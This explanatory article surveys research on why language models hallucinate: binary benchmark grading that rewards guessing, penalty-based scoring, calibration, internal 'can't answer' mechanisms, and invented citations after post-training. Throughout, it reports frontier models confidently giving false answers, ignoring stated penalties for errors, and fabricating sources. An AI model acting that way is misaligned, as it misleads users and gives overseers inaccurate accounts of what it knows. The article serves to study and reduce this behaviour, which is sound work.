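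In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game err forever, as long as its errors stay below a fixed share of its outputs. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection of candidate languages that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string. But all these collections are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that grammars or computer programs can define can be numbered this way, and for any collection that can be, a generator needs to make only finitely many errors. The new results therefore set no minimum error rate for a model of such a language.

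The singleton theorem and Guo and Li's memory bound do yield rates that the developer can compare with the measured 20%. The comparison requires knowing how many birthdays appeared only once in the training data, how well calibrated the model is, and how much information it has stored about each person.

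## The argument that grading rewards guessing

Assistants keep giving invented dates to users who would have accepted "I don't know", and limits on data and memory don't explain why. Kalai and colleagues blame binary grading, which gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

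Under binary grading, a model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers scores about 1 point, while a model that abstains every time scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the test-taker believes. Someone who is unsure can still give each plausible answer a probability of being right. The list of plausible answers is finite and at least one is right, so the probabilities add up to at least 1 and can't all be zero. Some answer therefore has a chance of earning the point, whereas abstaining has none.

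The proof assumes that "I don't know" is never the correct answer, which isn't true of every test. In one question from BBQ, a test for social bias, a Christian and a Muslim are running from a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. Access to a search engine doesn't affect the argument, because a model still gains by guessing whenever its search finds nothing.

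### What an error has to cost

Testers can discourage guessing by charging for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

> p − (1 − p) × L

The result is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A threshold of t therefore requires a penalty of L = t ÷ (1 − t). For example, a tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% confident must deduct 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points, for each error.

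| Threshold (t) | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

The calibrated model that is 60% confident on each of 100 questions should answer them all if the penalty for an error is 1 point, since 60 right and 40 wrong answers give it 20 points. If the penalty is 3 points, the same answers would score −60, so it should abstain on all of them.

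A tester can create the same incentive by giving 0 points for errors and t points for abstentions. If leaving a question blank earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense for a test-taker to answer only when more than 75% sure. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the one with penalties.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams have used them or an equivalent, as have earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. These exams give students the scoring rule in advance, but most AI tests with penalties have not given it to the model. Kalai and colleagues propose using open rubrics, which state the rule in the question itself, in the tests that developers already compete on.

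"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, no single model can be best unless it is always right. A model that guesses often will win if the penalty turns out to be small, and a more cautious one will win if it turns out to be large. Developers would also disagree about which hidden penalty was fair. Once the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers.

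### How ten benchmarks treat abstention

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without a "don't know" option. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix bugs in real software, and admitting failure earns the same score as submitting a patch that doesn't work.

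The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore earn a few points, but fewer than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, ranks models by accuracy but also reports their calibration error. Reporting calibration error doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

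The survey covers only ten tests, and abstaining means little in some of them. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, also includes tests outside the survey that accept "I don't know". But developers care about the ten tests in the survey. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published scores on several of the ten.

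### A cautious model that looks less knowledgeable

Kalai and colleagues also reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. They asked each of the 4,326 questions both as written and with an instruction that only correct answers count, so the model should always guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
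| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the original test evidently came from abstaining rather than from a weaker ability to answer the questions.

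The instruction to guess raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points. So roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Almost any user who minds being misled would have been better off if the model had abstained on those questions.

### The experiment with four frontier models

The main experiment tests whether a developer who follows test scores would adopt a method that reduces false answers. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all the SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple mitigation in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". An invented fact often changes from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's dates did in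 the birthday test.

The table gives each model's average score per question, first without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
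| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The mitigation lowers every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.61, but its wrong answers also fall, from about 28% of questions to 9%. (With a penalty of 1, the penalized score is the share right minus the share wrong, so the share wrong is accuracy minus the penalized score.) A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the mitigation, even though it removes nearly two errors for every correct answer it loses.

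With a penalty of 1, the mitigation helps all four models, whether or not the question states the rule. Stating the rule also raises the scores of the unmitigated models. Grok 4's score rises the most, from 0.02 to 0.22.

When the question states that errors carry no penalty, the mitigation also helps all four models, but by only one or two points. The question now includes an instruction never to abstain, so the mitigation picks the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The gain therefore comes from the second attempt and not from abstaining, which cannot improve accuracy, by the dominance argument. The result shows that a developer could use a method that adapts to the stated rule without losing accuracy.

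Kalai and colleagues also tested the models with stated penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave, not counting "I don't know", were right, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

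### Models that ignore the stated stakes

The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. In other experiments, models responded even less. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that the penalty for a wrong answer was between 1 and 100 points and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

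In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also found that it hardly changed how often models abstained. They then ignored each model's decision about whether to answer and applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. Because GPT-5-mini had answered questions despite reporting doubts, this raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

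The wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the penalty does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

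Moon tested whether models ignore the threshold because they can't judge their own chances of being right. The test showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. The models scored 0.04 on average, on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Since they barely used the threshold even when told the probability, judging their chances better wouldn't by itself have fixed how they decided whether to answer.

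Some models seem to have a confidence threshold for answering even when they aren't given one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when allowed to abstain but given no threshold, was more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 77%. Binary grading rewards a much less strict policy of answering at any level of confidence.

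An open rubric is meant to show in the score when a model isn't cautious in the right places, so that a developer has a reason to correct it. The rubric doesn't by itself make the model cautious in those places.

### Whether the grading causes the guessing

The survey and the experiment show that common tests reward guessing and that a method for reducing errors can lower accuracy. The incentive argument also requires that developers act on those scores and that models guess more as a result. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores shape the choice of data, designs and training methods throughout development, but they give no case of a developer rejecting a method because it lowered scores. Their experiment changes only the prompts and the scoring, not the models' training. Kalai and colleagues also say, in OpenAI's plain-language account, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

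Training can reward guessing more directly. Mohamadi and colleagues point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of post-training in which a program checks the model's answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the dominance argument applies to training itself. Training on human preferences can have a similar effect if the people comparing replies find "I don't know" unhelpful. If these rewards are the main cause, models would guess even without leaderboards, and new leaderboards would help only if developers also changed the rewards. Training the same model with different rewards would test whether they are the main cause.

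Developers' choices suggest that the pressure from leaderboards is real but limited. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions in the experiment when the prompt didn't mention scoring, which lowered its accuracy by 9 points. But newer models aren't always more cautious. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 had record accuracy on AA-Omniscience but also a very high rate of wrong guesses.

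Researchers also disagree about how much the incentive explains. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce false answers to zero, although Guo and Li's memory bound implies that this would also eliminate some true answers. Mohsin and colleagues list badly designed evaluations as one of four sources of false answers, along with fundamental limits, faulty data and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Ackermann and Emanuilov blame the transformer's design, so they would expect false answers to persist under any change in scoring.

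### Objections to scoring with penalties

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test that always states a confidence threshold measures something ordinary use seldom requires. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They reply that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the context, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and testers can't easily put a number on each case. They argue that stating even an arbitrary penalty makes the scoring clear. They add that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself, although assessing different harms is difficult.

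Customers may also prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, and WildBench's grading instructions seem to reflect this preference. Kalai and colleagues reply that stating the rubric in the question doesn't forbid guessing, because the question can specify no penalty for errors. They also cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which rank a wrong answer below no answer. Neither reply shows what customers choose. If people prefer assistants that always answer, developers will have a commercial reason to build them, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

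A heavy penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. At a penalty of 9, always abstaining scored higher than all four frontier models, but an assistant that always abstained would be useless. Kalai and colleagues would therefore test each model at several penalties, including zero, where abstaining earns nothing.

Moon's results show that a model that often abstains can leave out many answers worth giving. At a threshold of 0.5, the small models that had to choose between an answer and "I abstain" answered only 7% of the questions. Moon then made the decision outside the model, using the model's estimate of whether its answer was right, corrected against the known results for other questions in the same set. With this procedure, the models answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

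Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention is also crude. If asked for Kalai's birthday, the reply "sometime in autumn" is true and possibly useful, but a grader that expects an exact date would give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues say they kept the scheme simple on purpose, and that later tests should also handle hedged replies such as "I would guess".

### Who has adopted such scoring

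Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests will be enough to discourage guessing. They contrast guessing with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping it hardly affects a model's other scores, but a model that stops guessing loses points on most of the tests that developers report. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, noted that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted.

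Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 partly adopts this approach. It uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues say this is arguably better than plain accuracy, but they don't think a 50% threshold suits every situation. They suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompts, which would turn the test into an open rubric.

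Artificial Analysis also reports how often models guess wrongly, but separately from accuracy. Like Anthropic's net score, this figure supplements the established benchmarks without changing their scoring. On tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench, Kalai and colleagues found that a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

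## Whether models can tell what they do not know

The case against binary grading holds only if a model could have abstained on the questions it got wrong and still answered the others. It can do this only if something in the model differs between the two kinds of question. Otherwise, its false answers are unavoidable.

Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A is 60% confident on every question. Model B is 95% confident on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 7.5% confident on the other 40, of which it gets 3 right. Both models are calibrated and equally accurate. But Model B could abstain on the 40 low-confidence questions, which would remove 37 of its 40 errors and lose 3 correct answers. Model A's confidence is the same on every question, so it can't be used to choose which ones to skip.

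A better answering policy would therefore fix most of Model B's errors and none of Model A's. To find out which one real models resemble, researchers have to measure both whether a model's confidence is calibrated and how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence in each option by the probability it gave to that option's letter. When the prompt listed the options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on logic questions that were difficult for it. Calibration generally improved with size.

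Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 worked examples. Comparing four given answers is evidently easier than recognising that none of them is right, and abstaining is closer to the second task.

Researchers still cite two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that post-training damages calibration. The plots compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after reinforcement learning. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

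The damage may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models also looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that one adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how even a model's probabilities are, from 1 to 2.5. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. The adjustment adds no information about any question, so the post-trained model's probabilities must already have contained usable information about its uncertainty, but on a distorted scale. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a change of temperature can't repair.

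### Confidence when there are no options

A model can word the same answer to an open-ended question, such as one about a birthday, in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

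More than 650 evaluations tested models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps to locate the cause of poor calibration. The base model and a version trained only on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model to favour the replies that a judge preferred. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly attributes good calibration to training that imitates text, and poor calibration to DPO and two common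 kinds of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. Further training on examples after the reinforcement learning restored calibration on seven benchmark tasks.

A base model can be calibrated about meanings even though its training scored it only on the next word. The explanation extends Kalai and colleagues' argument about a single threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it couldn't lower its training penalty by adjusting, at each level of confidence, how much probability it gives its most probable answers.

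Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that pretraining finds these adjustments when the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its own answers would be distributed. They tested this by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the question alone. Models were better calibrated when their adapters' predictions were more accurate. To abstain, a model needs the same information about its possible answers before it commits to one.

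Writing out intermediate steps made models less well calibrated on the mathematics problems. It sometimes made them overconfident, but it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 replies.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues tried two methods that take less computation than asking a model the same question 50 times. In the first, the model answered a question and was then prompted to judge whether the proposed answer was true or false. Without worked examples, it tended to give "true" a probability near 50% whatever the answer. With twenty examples, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and it judged short answers more accurately when the prompt also included several of its other attempts. All the models judged smaller models' answers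 better than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

The second method estimates whether the model knows the answer before it proposes one. Kadavath and colleagues had the 52-billion-parameter model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. They then added an output to the model and trained the model to predict the share of attempts that would be right.

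To see how well this works, take one question that the model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong. The prediction ought to be higher for the first. The table gives the percentage of such pairs that the predictor put in the wrong order, where guessing would give 50%. (It is the published AUROC, a standard measure of separation, subtracted from 1.)

| Questions | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on four tasks |
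|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 14% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 7% | 1% |
| Last word of a passage | 39% | 15% |
| Writing Python functions | 31% | 12% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 38% | 25% |

The signal is good on trivia, though far from perfect. It transfers well to arithmetic and poorly to the other tasks. On the last-word task, the predictor trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything, so a model that abstained when scores were low would have withheld many answers it could have got right. Training on the first four tasks improved predictions on all of them. It also helped somewhat with the maths problems, which neither predictor had seen in training, but it made the predictor overconfident on them.

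The poor transfer suggests that such a predictor partly learns to recognize hard trivia questions, rather than gaps in this particular model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Predictors were somewhat better at forecasting their own model's successes than the other model's, but the effect was small. Better evidence that they track more than difficulty came from adding a document containing the answer to the prompt. This raised the predicted chance of knowing the answer, even though the predictor had trained only on questions without documents.

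A model can have a high chance of answering correctly without knowing the answer. Owain Evans, a co-author of *TruthfulQA*, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked a number at random.

### How a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

These methods can detect a sign of ignorance in a model, but not whether the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's internal activity with features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others. They then altered individual features to check that the model's output changed as they expected from the tracing.

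Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question, and the model answers only if something suppresses them. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and things, can suppress them. They did so when the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered "basketball". They were not active for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and the model declined. When researchers artificially activated them for Batkin, the model quite consistently said that he played chess.

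So at least one commercial model has a working signal of missing knowledge that determines whether it answers. But the signal depends on whether a name is familiar, not on whether the model has the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model had no suitable title to give.

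Kalai and colleagues report errors that fit this pattern. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a wrong title that would suit a machine-learning researcher. The dates, which ranged from 2002 to 2007, were also wrong. Nobody traced the features in those models, so the familiar name is only a possible explanation for the errors.

This kind of error is hard to classify as either irreducible or incentive-driven. A developer could raise the level of familiarity needed to override the model's default of declining to answer. The model would then invent fewer papers, but it would also decline some questions about Karpathy that it could answer. A signal that depended on whether the model knew the specific fact would avoid this trade-off, if training could produce one. The evidence for the mechanism is also limited to one model and a handful of prompts, and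 the Anthropic team says its tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model may also give a wrong answer even though it has stored the correct fact. How often this happens depends on what counts as storing a fact, and two studies define that very differently.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that estimates whether a candidate answer is right from the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer. They define a model as knowing a fact to the extent that right answers score above wrong ones, and as knowing it fully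 if every right answer scores above every wrong one.

The probe ranked answers better than any method that used only the model's output probabilities, including asking the model whether an answer was true. The advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers the model generated were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it first on 9% of all questions. So in about one in six of the cases where the model never produced the right answer, its internal activations still held enough information for the probe to rank that answer above all the wrong ones.

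Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data and trained it mostly on questions that the model could already answer, which makes it less likely that the probe learned the facts during its own training. A linear probe also has little room to store facts. However, a probe can show only that information is present in the model, not that the model used it when answering. Showing that a model knowingly gave a false answer would require further tests that compare what it represents as true with its answers.

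The probe is also a much weaker guide to the right answer than the phrase "hidden knowledge" implies. The models' ordinary answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 candidates raised this to 24%, although the candidates included a right answer for 44% of the questions.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses only a model's behaviour to judge whether it has stored a fact, so the method can also cover models whose internals are secret. The test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The model is given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and must either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without working through intermediate steps. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. It counts as known only if the model can also answer four ordinary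 questions about it without the article. Two of these follow the order of the original text, such as where Oasis first played, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. With intermediate steps, they failed to recall 11–12%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63% of those encoded facts. For the most-visited pages, it had encoded 99.5% of the facts and could directly recall 85% of the encoded ones.

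The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would appear to have encoded 99.75% of the facts and to know only 81%, even if the article's text made no difference. The definitions can't easily explain the results for intermediate reasoning steps, however, which show that the encoding test measures a real difference between facts. Among facts that the models optimised for such reasoning didn't know directly, the extra steps recovered 40–65% of those that were encoded and only 5–20% of those that weren't.

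The share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor could work out also depended on its size, falling from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion in Google's open Gemma 3 family. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore much more likely than one from a large model to involve a fact it never stored. The study's facts all come from Wikipedia, so even the obscure ones are better documented than a stranger's birthday. Its results don't contradict the singleton theorem, which concerns facts that are missing from the training data.

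Failed recall is a separate cause of false answers from missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, and letting the model reason for longer is often the best remedy. But longer reasoning helps the model abstain only if the model can detect that recall has failed. In this study, fewer than 5% of replies were partial answers, unverifiable or refusals, so a model that failed to recall a fact nearly always gave a wrong answer. The prompts asked only for an answer, so the models may have had better signs of failed recall than their replies showed.

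### Errors that come out the same every time

Asking a question again can catch an invented fact that changes between attempts, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ten attempts would mostly have returned "BMW", making the error look like knowledge. In this case, the probe ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

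The SimpleQA experiment with four frontier models gives a rough idea of how common repeated errors are. There, the mitigation kept an answer only if a second attempt agreed with it. The published scores imply these rates when the question didn't mention scoring:

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% |
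| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% |

About a third of the first three models' wrong answers came up twice, compared with two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5, probably because it had abstained on many of the questions where its answers would have varied. So a better answering policy removes the unstable errors first and leaves the stable ones, which are harder to detect.

Even a calibrated model will repeat some wrong answers. If it gives the same answer 76% of the time, that answer is still wrong on about a quarter of such questions. Reinforcement learning can worsen this by concentrating probability on fewer answers, so that a model repeats its answers more often without being right more often. *Know When You're Wrong* gives this as a reason to avoid detectors based on repeated sampling. It instead proposes asking the model to assess its answer once and reading the probability the model assigns to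 its verdict.

### What true examples alone cannot teach

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general limit on building a detector. It adapts the game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan used for generation. In this version, a detector sees valid examples from the adversary's set and can examine what a language model produces. It must eventually settle on whether the model produces anything outside that set.

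In the integer version of the game, a detector that has seen nothing below −7 can't tell whether a model's −8 is false or a valid number that hasn't come up yet. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting false answers from true examples alone is as hard as working out which candidate the adversary picked, so it is impossible for most of the interesting lists of candidates.

As with generation, the problem becomes solvable for every list that can be numbered once the examples include false statements labelled as false. The theorem therefore does not apply to the methods above, because Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor on a model's failures as well as its successes, and Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on both right and wrong answers. Developers who want a model to recognise its own false answers will also need to collect and label examples of them.

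Labels can't help with every error, however. If Guo and Li are right that a model with limited memory stores some falsehoods so that they look identical to facts, no detector that relies on that memory can tell them apart.

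## Whether changing the incentive changes the error rate

A model may answer every question even if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To find out whether training causes this, researchers have compared models before and after post-training, or trained copies of the same model with different rewards.

### Invented sources before and after post-training

Naboulsi measured how often open models invented sources at different stages of post-training. The tests covered three model families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and four versions from each: the base model, a version trained on example conversations, that version after DPO, and the final release. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before asking the models any questions.

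The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 concern works that don't exist. Each of the twelve models answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source. The last asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

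The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi's software looked them up in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search then checked most of them, including all those the databases hadn't confirmed. An answer counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one invented source, so an answer with no sources didn't count.

On the obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Across all the questions, asking for citations had opposite effects on base and post-trained models:

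| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Citations requested | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Longer answers have more room for citations, but length doesn't explain the whole increase. When the prompt asked post-trained models for several paragraphs without mentioning sources, the rate was about 45%, 28 points lower than when it asked for citations.

The direction of these differences is more reliable than the exact rates. Naboulsi checked 60 citations that the judging model had labeled as fabricated and agreed that 48 of them were. An earlier version of the analysis, which accepted every match the databases reported, gave a rate of 57.2% instead of 73.7% for post-trained models when the prompt asked for citations.

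### Why the missing extra rise matters

Naboulsi included the obscure works to separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of reward. A small model is unlikely to remember an obscure work, so it is hardly better at citing one than at citing a work that doesn't exist. Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught models to invent sources, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where a real source exists but the model can't recall it.

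Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication on well-known works by about 2.4. The multiplier was 9% larger on obscure works, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% smaller to 21% larger, so post-training did not clearly have a greater effect on obscure works than on well-known ones.

With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result was weak evidence by itself. Naboulsi added three more models from the original plan, which raised the chance to 83%. With fifteen models, the multiplier for obscure works was 7% smaller than for well-known ones, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 1% larger.

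Post-training changes many things at once, so we can't tell from a general rise in fabrication what caused it. A model may cite more sources only because it has learned to write like an assistant. An extra rise on obscure works would have been better evidence that models had learned to bluff when they had no real source to give. There was no extra rise, which fits a general habit of supplying sources.

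The null result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, though. Their dominance argument applies to every question the model is unsure about, so it doesn't depend on a rise specific to obscure works.

The timing of the rise is harder to explain by rewards alone. The odds of fabrication were 10 times as high as in the base models after training on example conversations and 17 times as high after DPO, and they rose no further in the final releases. Most of the rise therefore came from imitating examples, before any training that scored or compared the model's own answers.

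### Citing more often or citing worse

Base models rarely cite anything, which limits how often they can invent a source. The published counts, pooled over the four prompts, show the size of this effect. Each cell gives the figure for the base model, then the final release.

| Family | Answers with a citation | Answers with an invented source | Share of citing answers with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
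| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |

In two of the three model families, answers that cited sources were about as likely to include an invented one after post-training as before. These models fabricated more mainly because they cited sources more often. The 8-billion-parameter model's citing answers became more likely to include an invented source, but in its final version they also contained more citations, about 1.8 each compared with 1.2, and a single invented source was enough for an answer to count. The comparison is rough, since base and post-trained models may have cited sources on different questions.

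The base models' fabrication rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8% because they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall isn't a sign of caution either. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later, did the opposite, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. With that model included, the base models' average fell only from 11.9% to 10.1%.

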